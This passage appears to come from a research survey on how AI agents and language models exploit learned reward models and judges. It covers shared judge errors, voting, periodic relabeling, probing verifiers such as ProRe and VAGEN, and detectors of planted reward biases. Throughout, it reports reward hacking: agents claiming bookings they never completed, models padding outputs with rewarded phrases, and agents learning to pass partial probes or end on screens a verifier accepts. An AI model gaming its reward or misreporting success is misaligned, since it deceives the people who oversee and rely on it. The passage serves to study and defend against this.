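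The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, because they would be identical if an answer's true quality were lower and every judge's error higher by the same amount. If four judges each give a booking 0.9, the booking may be good, or it may be bad and all four may have overrated it equally. Telling which is true requires information about quality from outside the panel.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much harm a limited search can do. If a system draws $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score, that score exceeds the answer's true quality on average by at most

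$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset and $v$ is a measure of the spread of $\bar e$, which equals its variance if the errors are normally distributed. The chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. With 32 answers and no offset, the first bound is 2.6 standard deviations of a single judge's error for one judge, 2.1 for four judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.9 for an unlimited number of such judges. Searching through 256 answers raises the four-judge bound back to 2.6, so an eightfold larger search cancels the benefit of the extra judges.

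These bounds assume the judges use a common scale, very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and the answers come from a fixed source. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the assumption about errors must still hold given everything the search has found. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because it changes the policy in response to the reward, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover such training.

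In 120 simulated settings that met the assumptions, the average results never exceeded the bounds. The loss in quality was at most 12% of its bound, so the bound is very cautious. A test with real judges used school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and a panel of five judges scored them. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer to choose from. The three rules for combining scores were practically tied, with 12 correct choices using the mean score and 13 each using the worst-case rule and the variance penalty. Using only the judge that had performed best on separate data gave 9. Averaged over all possible panels, moving from one judge to five increased correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the panel overrated its choices.

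Measuring quality with another model creates a further problem. If that model underrates an answer, every judge appears to overrate it, so the model's own noise looks like an error shared by the whole panel. In another of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four judges seemed to be worth about 1.5 independent ones, but the true figure may be higher because of this effect. Afrin and Shihab propose removing it by using two independent measures of quality, and confirmed in simulation that this works. It is harder in practice, because two language models used as measures may also share errors.

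### Four readings by one judge

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind OpenWebRL, used voting to train agents on desktop and phone tasks. GPT-4o generated the training tasks. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged each attempt four times, with random sampling, and the attempt was rewarded only if all four verdicts were positive. The judge received the instruction and every screenshot, but not the agent's messages, because these could contain false claims of success. With 725 desktop tasks and 64 attempts at each, one pass requires about 186,000 verdicts.

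To test the design, they labelled a sample of runs by hand and measured four versions of the judge. They then trained an agent with each version and tested each agent with OSWorld's checkers on tasks in a browser, an email program and a video player. The table compares the three versions that received every screenshot.

| Judge's input | Readings | Precision | Successes accepted | Trained agent's success |
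|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and agent's messages | One | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | One | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only | Four, unanimous | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The fourth version received only the final screenshot. It had a precision of 47.5%, accepted 40.4% of the true successes, and also led to a low success rate. Of the three judges in the table, the one that accepted the most true successes produced the worst agent. The unanimous vote produced the best one, although it rejected nearly half of the true successes. Yang, Su and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives, because a positive reward tells the agent what to do, while a negative one gives it less specific guidance. The experiment with artificial errors in *The Illusion of Diversity* also suggested this. But adjacent agents in the table differ by only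 1.6 points, on a limited set of tasks, and both kinds of error change at once. The results therefore support stricter judging in this case, but they don't show how many true successes are worth rejecting to avoid one false positive.

The vote removed about 40% of the judge's false acceptances and 17% of its correct ones (calculated from the precision and the share of successes accepted). If the four readings had been independent, a judge that accepts 61.7% of true successes would have accepted only $0.617^4$ of them, or about 14%, in all four. The actual figure was 51.1%, so the judge mostly repeated its verdicts. Repeated reading can correct a verdict that depends on chance, but it usually won't catch a failed run that the judge reliably accepts.

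The complete method raised the overall OSWorld success rate of the agent UI-TARS-7B from 17.7% to 20.2%. The final stage of training used the test tasks, with rewards from the judge instead of the checkers. On tasks that can be completed, success rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. OSWorld also has 30 impossible tasks, on which the agent should report failure. The published averages imply that its success on these fell from about 90% to 70%.

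Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge may have lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognize an impossible task. They had already added invented impossible tasks to the training to limit the problem. In their smaller test, the agent's success rate on impossible tasks was 41.3% when trained with the invented tasks and 22.1% when trained without them.

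### Votes among different models

Different models might be expected to make more varied errors than one model read repeatedly. Sun and colleagues tested this with the judges in *OSReward*. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Among the top judges, kappa was about 0.71. If two judges each accept half of the runs, this corresponds to the same verdict on roughly 85% of them. Using models from different companies made little difference. Across all 27 judges, kappa averaged 0.731 for pairs from the same model family and 0.709 for pairs from different families.

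Kappa measures agreement between judges, and judges can agree because both are right. Two judges with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 82% of runs, which gives a kappa of 0.64 if each accepts half of the runs. A kappa of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence of shared errors.

Sun and colleagues combined the three best judges by majority vote. Each judge was about 90% accurate, so the vote would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent, but it gained about one point over the best judge. Requiring all three judges to accept could have reduced false acceptances further but increased false rejections.

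Sun and colleagues also calculated that an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that always picks a judge with the right verdict if there is one, would be 99% accurate. This is weak evidence that a better way of combining the judges could nearly solve the problem, because careless judges can also raise an oracle's score. A judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would together give it 100%. In *OSReward*, Qwen3-VL-30B accepts 99.8% of successes and GPT-5.2 rejects 92.2% of failures, so an oracle with only these two would be right on at least 95% of runs. A real system has to decide which judge to believe without knowing the answer. Sun and colleagues suggest rewards that reflect the judges' confidence instead of a hard vote, but leave this to future work.

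### Agreement as a filter

Although voting helped so little, Sun and colleagues used agreement between judges to choose the training data for OS-Shepherd, because someone building a dataset can discard the runs that judges disagree on, whereas voting has to produce a verdict on every run.

In the invented three-judge panel, with a correlation of 0.5 and 30% true successes, a single judge mislabels 15.5% of runs and a majority vote mislabels 11.5%. If the developer keeps only runs on which all three judges agree, 81% of the runs remain, and 9.9% of those are mislabeled. Nearly all of the remaining errors come from runs on which the judges shared a wrong verdict, and most of those are false successes.

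The evidence that such labels were good enough is indirect. After training on them, the 9-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human verdicts in *OSReward* on 86.1% of runs, up from 76.7%. The comparison covers the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed or how many filtered labels were wrong.

### Judges with different evidence

Judges on a panel can also receive different inputs. For the OS-Shepherd data, Sun and colleagues varied the number and choice of screenshots as well as the models. Varying the screenshots probably added little diversity, since in their earlier tests it changed about as many verdicts as rerunning the same judge. Removing the agent's text changed far more verdicts but made the judges less accurate. A weaker judge disagrees more often partly because it is wrong more often, so Sun and colleagues argue that diversity helps only between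 judges of similar accuracy.

ZeroGUI's results suggest that the choice of evidence given to the judge can matter as much as voting. Withholding the agent's messages raised the judge's precision by 9.4 points, and requiring a unanimous vote then raised it by another 7.8. Neither project trained an agent on a vote between judges that received different parts of the record.

In the hotel example, one judge could receive the agent's messages and actions, and another only the screenshots. If the agent claims a booking while the date fields are still empty, the first judge may accept the run, but the second has good reason to reject it. Requiring both to accept would block this false claim. But if the user had asked only for the price of breakfast, the same rule might reject a correct run, because the second judge wouldn't have the agent's answer. And if the agent mistook the room-only rate for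 one that included breakfast and never opened a page that listed the rate, both judges could accept the booking, since neither would have a record of the error.

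## Does retraining the reward model on fresh labels help?

In *periodic relabeling*, people label some of the agent's latest runs, and the reward model is retrained on the new labels. This can correct an error shared by every model in a panel, because people can check outside evidence, such as a hotel's reservations. Experiments with video games and text suggest that relabeling has to continue for as long as the agent trains, because the agent can find new exploits after a single correction.

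### The relabeling loop

The developer repeats five steps:

1. Train the agent for a while with the current reward model.
2. Take a sample of the agent's latest runs.
3. Have people, or another trusted source, label each run a success or a failure.
4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new labels together.
5. Rescore any stored runs that training will use again, then return to step 1.

The developer collects fresh success labels but keeps the task the same throughout, so a correct booking still needs the same room, dates and breakfast. WebRL does roughly the opposite by renewing the tasks.

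The retraining loop targets errors that become common because the agent changes. The reward model described earlier accepts 95% of true successes, 20% of ordinary failures and 99% of one unusual kind of failure, which in this example is a booking that stops at the review page. The table shows the model's results for two versions of an agent.

| | Starting agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 30% | 40% |
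| Ordinary failures | 69% | 20% |
| Bookings that stop at the review page | 1% | 40% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 84% | 54% |
| Reward model's precision | 66% | 47% |

The reward model is the same in both columns. A developer who keeps testing it on the starting agent's runs will measure 84% accuracy throughout training, even though more than half of the runs it now accepts are failures. Of 100 accepted runs, about two would be review-page bookings at the start and about 49 later, so labeling the later runs gives the developer far more information about this error.

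### Evidence from games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the true score. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips rather than judging whole runs, and a reward predictor learned to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. The agent trained on the predicted reward while contractors compared new clips of its behaviour.

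To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with labels collected only at the beginning. They computed these labels from the true score, using 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. These agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a predictor trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

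In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) showed that a new agent may exploit a reward model even when that model was trained on labels from a complete training run. They trained agents on nine games using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, collecting 500 at the start and the rest throughout training. They then froze the final reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

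The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though its frozen reward model had already learned from the full set of labels, which should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The old labels had corrected errors that the first agent exposed, but the new agent found errors that they had not corrected.

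Ibarz and colleagues observed lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. When labeling continued, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. New labels can correct an exploit once it appears often enough in the sampled clips.

Fresh labels can introduce errors as well as remove them. Most of these experiments used labels computed from the game score, which are more consistent than human labels. Human labels gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The labelers tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and the agent trained on the resulting reward got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

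### Looking for exploits before the agent finds them

In the methods above, the agent has to start exploiting an error before anyone can label it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues searched for such errors in advance in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned model of the environment to generate imaginary behaviour for a user to label. It looks for behaviour that has the highest or lowest predicted reward, that several reward models disagree on, or that is unlike anything labelled before. If the user rejects behaviour with a high predicted reward, the search has found a potential exploit.

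In one test, an agent had to move across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The demonstrations started in the lower left corner and moved up and to the right, so the reward model wrongly gave high scores to positions far beyond the goal. The first high-reward positions ReQueST queried were in that area. A simulated user labelled them neutral, and retraining corrected the error. Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in the opposite corner, close to the trap. With ReQueST's reward model, it never entered the trap, while agents trained on labels of real behaviour failed 75% of the time.

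Changing the starting point favoured ReQueST, because real behaviour during training rarely came near the trap. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Omitting only the high-reward queries didn't hurt performance in this task, so the other kinds of query were enough to correct the reward there.

For a booking agent, ReQueST would need a model that predicts what the website does after every click. A copy of the site could replace this model, and a second agent could search the copy for failed bookings that the reward model scores highly. The second agent could miss some exploits, and the bookings it finds would need reliable labels.

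### Revising the reward while a language model trains

Two projects from September and October 2026 revise the reward while training a language model to write. In both, other language models read the latest responses and change the scoring rules. Neither project collects new human success labels.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model with 35 billion parameters on replies to counselling patients and on short stories. Every five training steps, a second model examined 32 recent responses and their scores, looking for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could add one penalty at a time, such as for asking several questions at once. A third model then checked every new response against the list, and the training reward became

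$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n,$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ the number of penalties that apply. The method, called Dynalize, drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it. The table compares it with training on the reward model alone for 200 steps, using separate benchmarks scored by a language model.

| Training reward | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, final | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, final |
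|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, quality peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced the decline. The model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmarks, which could have biased the comparison, but scores from two other models showed the same pattern in the counselling conversations.

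Baldo and colleagues also tested whether one retraining could replace the evolving penalties. They added about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies to the original set of about 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a highly scored reply that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one. They then trained a new policy on the retrained reward model alone. The policy's benchmark score still rose and then fell as the reward increased, and most of its exploits were new.

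The reward model's accuracy on its ordinary test data was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so this test didn't reveal either set of exploits. Nobody collected more labels while the second policy trained, so the experiment doesn't show that periodic relabeling fails. It does show, as the frozen Atari models did, that labels from one training run may not cover the exploits of the next.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied several rounds of retraining, with a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

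In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 look for weaknesses in the reward every five training steps and propose several changes. These could alter the criteria, but also how a judge turned them into scores or how to combine several scores. Each new version rescored the same stored responses, and replaced the current version only if it corrected the problem while still scoring good responses properly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and role-play, and measured quality by averaging the verdicts of three other models.

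| Reward during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Criteria that change during training (two earlier methods) | 56.2 and 56.4 | 59.6 and 58.6 |
| EvoRS's final version, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, revised during training | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS made little difference in writing, where it beat the best alternative by half a point, but it made a substantial difference in role-play. In a separate check of the writing outputs, the rate of known exploits was 6.5% with EvoRS, 7.7% before training, and 10.1% to 14.7% with the four earlier methods.

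The most relevant result is in the second-to-last row, where EvoRS's final reward worked much less well for role-play when a new policy trained on it from the start, even though it included every revision made during training. New exploits could explain this, as in the Atari experiments. A reward adjusted to an advanced policy might also be poor at telling a new policy's better responses from its worse ones. Li and colleagues note that their approach still needs to be validated with agents that use tools.

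A discriminator also changes throughout training and needs no new human labels, but its updates don't use information about which runs succeeded. Ibarz and colleagues combined the two kinds of supervision by automatically labelling demonstration clips as better than the agent's earliest clips, in addition to using the ordinary comparisons. This helped in three games that require extensive exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrators had missed a useful strategy.

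### What a test on computer agents would need

Some agent systems already update their reward models. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) describes one for graphical interfaces, in which reward models assess each action the agent proposes. Two feedback loops use the collected data to improve the reward models and the agent. When both change together, a rise in the agent's success rate alone doesn't show how much the newer reward models contributed.

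*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) compares several judges while keeping the agent, tasks and training method fixed. Its best judge raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 19.7% to 23.9%. The same design could compare a refreshed judge with a frozen one. Both should learn from the same total number of labels, since extra labels can help regardless of when they arrive. The frozen judge would get all its labels before its agent starts training, while the refreshed judge would get them in batches from its agent's latest runs. Task checkers would measure both agents' success rates.

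### Who supplies the labels

Relabeling can correct an error only if the new labels don't repeat it. Using a stronger judge costs less than human review, but the reward model still learns the judge's mistakes. When Bu and colleagues had experts recheck the verdicts of ZeroGUI's voting judge on runs from 500 computer tasks, the experts agreed with 76.6% of them. At that rate, about 23% of the judge's fresh labels on runs of similar difficulty would be wrong.

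If the judge reliably accepts bookings that stop at the review page, each refresh will add more of them to the training data, labeled as successes. OpenWebRL's small judge learned from GPT-4.1, so relabeling with GPT-4.1 would likewise confirm any mistakes the judge had learned from that model.

### Which runs to label

Every false success is an accepted run, so reviewers looking for exploits should mostly label accepted runs. For the starting agent in the earlier table, bookings that stop at the review page make up 1% of all runs but 2.3% of accepted ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a reviewer would need to check 299 runs sampled from all runs, or 130 sampled from accepted runs. Some labels should still go to rejected runs, because otherwise retraining can't correct the reward model when it rejects real successes, such as bookings made by an unusual route.

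Another option is to label the runs on which several reward models disagree, but the evidence for this is mixed. Christiano and colleagues selected clips by disagreement among three predictors, but on some tasks random selection worked better. Ibarz and colleagues used random clips because selecting by disagreement was no better and slowed the updates. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, however, removing the queries chosen by disagreement hurt performance, while removing any other kind of query did not. None of these experiments involved whole browser runs. Some of the labels should also go to runs on which all the reward models agree, since the models may share an error.

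A random sample also gives a fair estimate of the false-acceptance rate on the current agent's runs, because the reward model's scores don't affect which runs are chosen.

### Working out a label budget

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the scale of OpenWebRL, with 90 rounds of about 600 runs each, and can collect up to 1,000 human labels. If reviewing a run takes five minutes, one reviewer would need about 83 hours to label 1,000 runs. Using three independent reviewers per run, as in *OSReward*, would raise the total to 250 hours. Short game clips are much faster to label. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at roughly five hours of work.

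The developer uses 400 labels for the initial reward model and 600 for accepted runs during training. Just after one refresh, an exploit appears in 1% of accepted runs, and its odds then double every three rounds. The table shows what happens by the next refresh under three schedules.

| Rounds between refreshes | Labels per refresh | Exploit's share of accepted runs | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
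| 5 | 35 | 3% | 67% |
| 15 | 120 | 24% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 300 | 91% | Over 99% |

When the reward model is refreshed every five rounds, the first refresh may miss the exploit. But the chance of having found it by the second refresh is 99%, and the exploit's share is still only 9% by then. In this example, small, frequent batches limit the damage better than large, rare ones.

Labeling one or two examples of an exploit may hardly change a reward model trained on hundreds of labels. The developer could search the other runs for similar endings, such as a final page headed "Review your booking", and label more of those. The developer should therefore save some of the planned labeling for exploits found later.

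### Late corrections and returning exploits

If an exploit has spread too far, the agent may have trouble unlearning it even after the reward model is correct. Suppose 91% of runs on a task stop at the review page, and the retrained reward model rejects them all. Nearly half of the GRPO groups of eight would consist entirely of such runs and provide no training signal. If only 24% of runs stopped there, this would almost never happen.

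One remedy is to return to an earlier version of the agent. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimization. But a restarted agent may find other exploits, as the Atari agents did with frozen reward models, so the reward model still needs fresh labels.

Reusing stored runs can also delay the effect of retraining. If the runs keep their original scores, a booking that stopped at the review page still has a reward of 1. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by storing the agent's experience without rewards and scoring it with the current reward model each time they trained on it.

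Old labels are also worth keeping because new samples no longer contain a mistake once the agent stops making it. A reward model trained only on new samples could start accepting the mistake again, and the agent could then return to it. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. kept their earlier comparisons and added new ones. In the story experiment by Baldo et al., a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, dropped out, and had to be added again at step 45.

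## What does checking by independent means add?

A reviewer who can open the hotel's reservation list will catch an agent that stopped at the review page without completing the booking, however convincing that page looks. Software can sometimes gather the same evidence after a run. A developer can use such a check to improve the reward or to measure how often the reward is wrong. The same check can't do both for long, because training on it reinforces any failures it misses.

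### Sending a second agent to look

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, judge phone agents by sending another agent into the apps after the run. (They are not the Dai and colleagues who studied unsupported text answers.) Applied to the hotel booking, their method, ProRe, would work like this:

1. A general language model, the *reasoner*, receives the instruction. It works out what a completed booking would leave behind and writes a short *probing task*, such as "Find the guest's latest reservation and show its dates and rate".
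2. After the booking agent finishes, an *evaluator agent* carries out the probing task by opening the guest's account page.
3. The evaluator agent reduces both records to short claims. One claim from the booking run might be "The agent selected 14–16 May and reported the booking as done", and one from the probe "The account lists no reservations".
4. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims, then marks whether the remaining ones confirm, contradict or complement each other. Here the account page contradicts the agent's report, so the run fails.

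Probing is easier than doing the task because the evaluator only has to reach the right page. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, one agent completed 66.7% of probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps. But a third of the probes failed, and a failed probe can look like a failed task. For example, if the evaluator never finds the account page, the reasoner may conclude that there is no reservation.

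Across runs by three phone agents, ProRe agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that read only the record. Dai and colleagues also tested ProRe by adding its parts one at a time. The published percentages fit 116 runs, of which 55 had failed. Without probing, the reasoner accepted 9 of the failures and rejected 4 of the 61 successes. With probing, but with raw screens in place of claims, it accepted only 2 failures but rejected 8 successes, perhaps because it mistook failed probes for failed tasks. With probing and claims, it accepted 4 failures and rejected 4 successes. Probing with claims therefore more than halved the false acceptances without rejecting more successes, although the difference is only five runs.

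### Reading the record before probing

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that ProRe probes too much and uses the run itself too little. Their system, VAGEN, gives both jobs to a single verifier agent. The verifier starts with the instruction, the last screenshot and a one-sentence summary of each step, written by another model that leaves out the acting agent's plans. If this evidence is clear, the verifier gives its verdict immediately. Otherwise, it opens whichever earlier screenshots seem relevant. It acts in the environment, through shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard, only if those screenshots don't settle the matter.

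In one run, the user wanted to silence notifications on a Linux desktop. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked "Do Not Disturb", but the panel closed before any screenshot could show whether the switch had moved. The agent reported success. The verifier found two earlier screenshots inconclusive and noticed a notification still on the desktop. It then opened the panel itself and found the switch off, which no judge could have established from the agent's screenshots alone.

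Cui and colleagues compared the methods on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Every judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shares of failures accepted are calculated from the published precision, accuracy and share of successes accepted.

| Judge | Successes accepted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs | Failures accepted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs | Successes accepted, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs | Failures accepted, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's runs |
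|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's judge (screenshots only) | 88% | 25% | 79% | 10% |
| ProRe | 91% | 19% | 82% | 9% |
| VAGEN | 95% | 11% | 90% | 5% |

VAGEN was the most accurate on both agents' runs, at about 93%. But all three judges accepted the stronger agent's failures at more than twice the rate of the weaker agent's. Those failures may have looked more like successes, in which case a verifier's error rate could also rise as training improves the agent.

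These figures rely on human review because the benchmark's own checkers were too strict. Two annotators re-examined the roughly 159 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the checkers had rejected, and agreed that 34 had succeeded. In one of these, the checker had rejected the run because the agent changed the browser's language with a shell command instead of through the menus.

### What probing costs and what agents gain

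Cui and colleagues tested the value of probing by removing the verifier's tools for acting in the environment. Its accuracy, measured against the checkers, fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the stronger agent's runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on the weaker agent's. Probing therefore added about five points of accuracy, but it also raised the number of images the verifier processed per run from roughly 5 to 12, compared with 24 for ProRe.

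Dai and colleagues put ProRe's cost at $0.063 per run, compared with $0.010 to $0.017 for judges that only read the record. Writing the probing task and comparing the claims account for the whole $0.063, so the figure seems to exclude running the evaluator agent and the phone emulator.

When the verifier ProRe rejected an attempt, the agent tried again, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. This gain did not come from training, so the agents had no chance to adapt to ProRe's mistakes.

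Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. That requires about 96,000 verdicts, which would cost about $6,000 at ProRe's price and $1,200 at $0.013 each. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward and to 30.5% with ProRe. Judges that only read the record also improved the agent, but by less.

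With 361 test tasks, each of these success rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gap between VAGEN and ProRe could be due to chance. The task checkers supplied the final scores, so the agent improved on a measure that wasn't used in training. But Cui and colleagues don't compare this improvement with the rise in the learned reward, so exploitation could account for part of that rise.

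### What a probe can't reach, and what it can disturb

A probe helps only if the evidence still exists and the verifier has permission to read it. Someone training an agent on a live hotel site might be able to open the guest's account but not the hotel's database. The final state also may not show how the agent reached it. If the user wanted the agent to read the cancellation terms before paying, a correct reservation doesn't show whether it did.

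If 16 training attempts at the same booking share one guest account, the verifier may find a reservation that another attempt made. Each attempt needs its own account, or at least a reference number that links the reservation to that attempt.

The evaluator can also change the evidence it is checking. Suppose the booking agent stopped at the review page, and the evaluator presses "confirm" while looking for the reservation. The hotel now has a booking that the booking agent never made. ProRe's instructions tell the reasoner to discard claims about the evaluator's own effects, but the booking remains in place.

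Restoring the environment before each probe would be safer, but Cui and colleagues note that snapshots are slow and that replaying the agent's actions doesn't always lead to the same state. When they ran VAGEN several times on one environment, they told it to only read and had another model screen its actions. Accuracy was only slightly lower without these restrictions, which suggests that the verifier rarely damaged important evidence. They still recommend a sandbox with limited permissions. For the hotel, that could be a login that can view reservations but not make or change them.

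### Could an agent learn to pass the probes?

An agent can produce a false report more easily than a false entry in the hotel's reservation list, because it usually has to book something to get an entry there. Probing therefore removes many of the easiest exploits, but a probe that checks only part of the task still allows others.

Some of ProRe's published probing tasks have this weakness. When the instruction was to delete duplicate expenses but keep one copy of each, the probing task was to verify that the list had no duplicates. An agent that deleted every expense would pass that check. When the instruction was to move a note to another folder, the evaluator had to find the note in the new folder, so an agent could pass by copying it. The reasoner also receives claims about the agent's actions, so it might notice these mistakes. But if it sometimes missed them, training could make them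 more common.

VAGEN is vulnerable in a different way, because its verifier stops as soon as the evidence seems clear. An agent could learn to end on screens that the verifier accepts without probing. The step summaries also retain the agent's descriptions of the screen, which may be false. A developer could probe a random sample of the runs that VAGEN accepts early and check whether the share that actually succeeded falls during training. Neither project reports such a test.

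### Evaluators that share the reward's errors

When a verifier supplies the reward, detecting exploitation requires another source of evidence. OpenWebRL used the same model, GPT-4.1, to reward the agent in the main training run and to score the evaluations during training. GPT-4.1 also selected the successful demonstrations for the warm-up and labelled both the runs used to train the small judge and the 500 runs used to test it.

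Yang and colleagues drew those 500 runs from different stages of training, which is a good way to include behaviour that appears late. But the small judge's 89.8% agreement with its teacher, GPT-4.1, and its F1 score of 92.1% (which combines precision with the share of successes accepted) measure only how well it learned to imitate that model.

The same judge did much worse against human labels on *AgentRewardBench*, where its F1 score was 72.7% and 27% of the runs it accepted had failed. Only part of the drop comes from changing the labels, because the runs also came from other agents, with unfamiliar actions and less feedback from the browser. Yang and colleagues consider the result a lower bound.

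The final benchmark scores are more independent because GPT-4o judged WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini judged Online-Mind2Web. But a lenient judge can still count many failed tasks as successes, even if it never supplied the reward.

Suppose the WebVoyager judge accepted all of this agent's successes and 45% of its failures, the lowest false-acceptance rate that Rosset and colleagues found for that judge. If that rate held while the agent's WebVoyager score rose from 60.2% to 74.1% during reinforcement learning, its true success rate would have risen from 28% to 53%. But the scores would be the same if true success had stayed at 28% and the judge's false-acceptance rate had risen from 45% to 64%. The second explanation may be unlikely, but only evidence from outside the judge can rule it out.

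### What planted biases reveal

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, which makes it hard to test a detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the error themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to follow written instructions or answer health questions. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. A second judge checked for a planted feature, such as particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the model's own answer, or a certain format. The training reward was

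$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Typically, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They dated the onset to the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. By construction, the average gap is half the share of all answers that earn the bonus, so the two signals measure nearly the same thing. An onset therefore shows that the feature has spread, but the clean score may not have fallen by then.

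The table also gives the odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the planted feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

| Task and planted feature | Early odds ratio | Onset (training step) | Onset according to the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
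| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The model learned to exploit a bias later if the favored feature was initially rarer in good answers than in poor ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning suppresses such a feature at first, whereas a feature common in good answers spreads along with them. If so, a booking agent might exploit tidy confirmation messages early, because they often accompany real bookings. But six runs on text tasks are little evidence for this prediction.

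The best detector was a language-model agent that received only the training logs, which contained prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began to spread. Its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the onset was uncertain and ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six onsets.

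All six runs contained a planted shortcut, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Comparing early answers with late ones also makes an onset easier to locate in hindsight than during training. Web agents may be harder to monitor than these text models, because a missing click on "confirm" adds no new words to the log, while a new catchphrase is easy to count.

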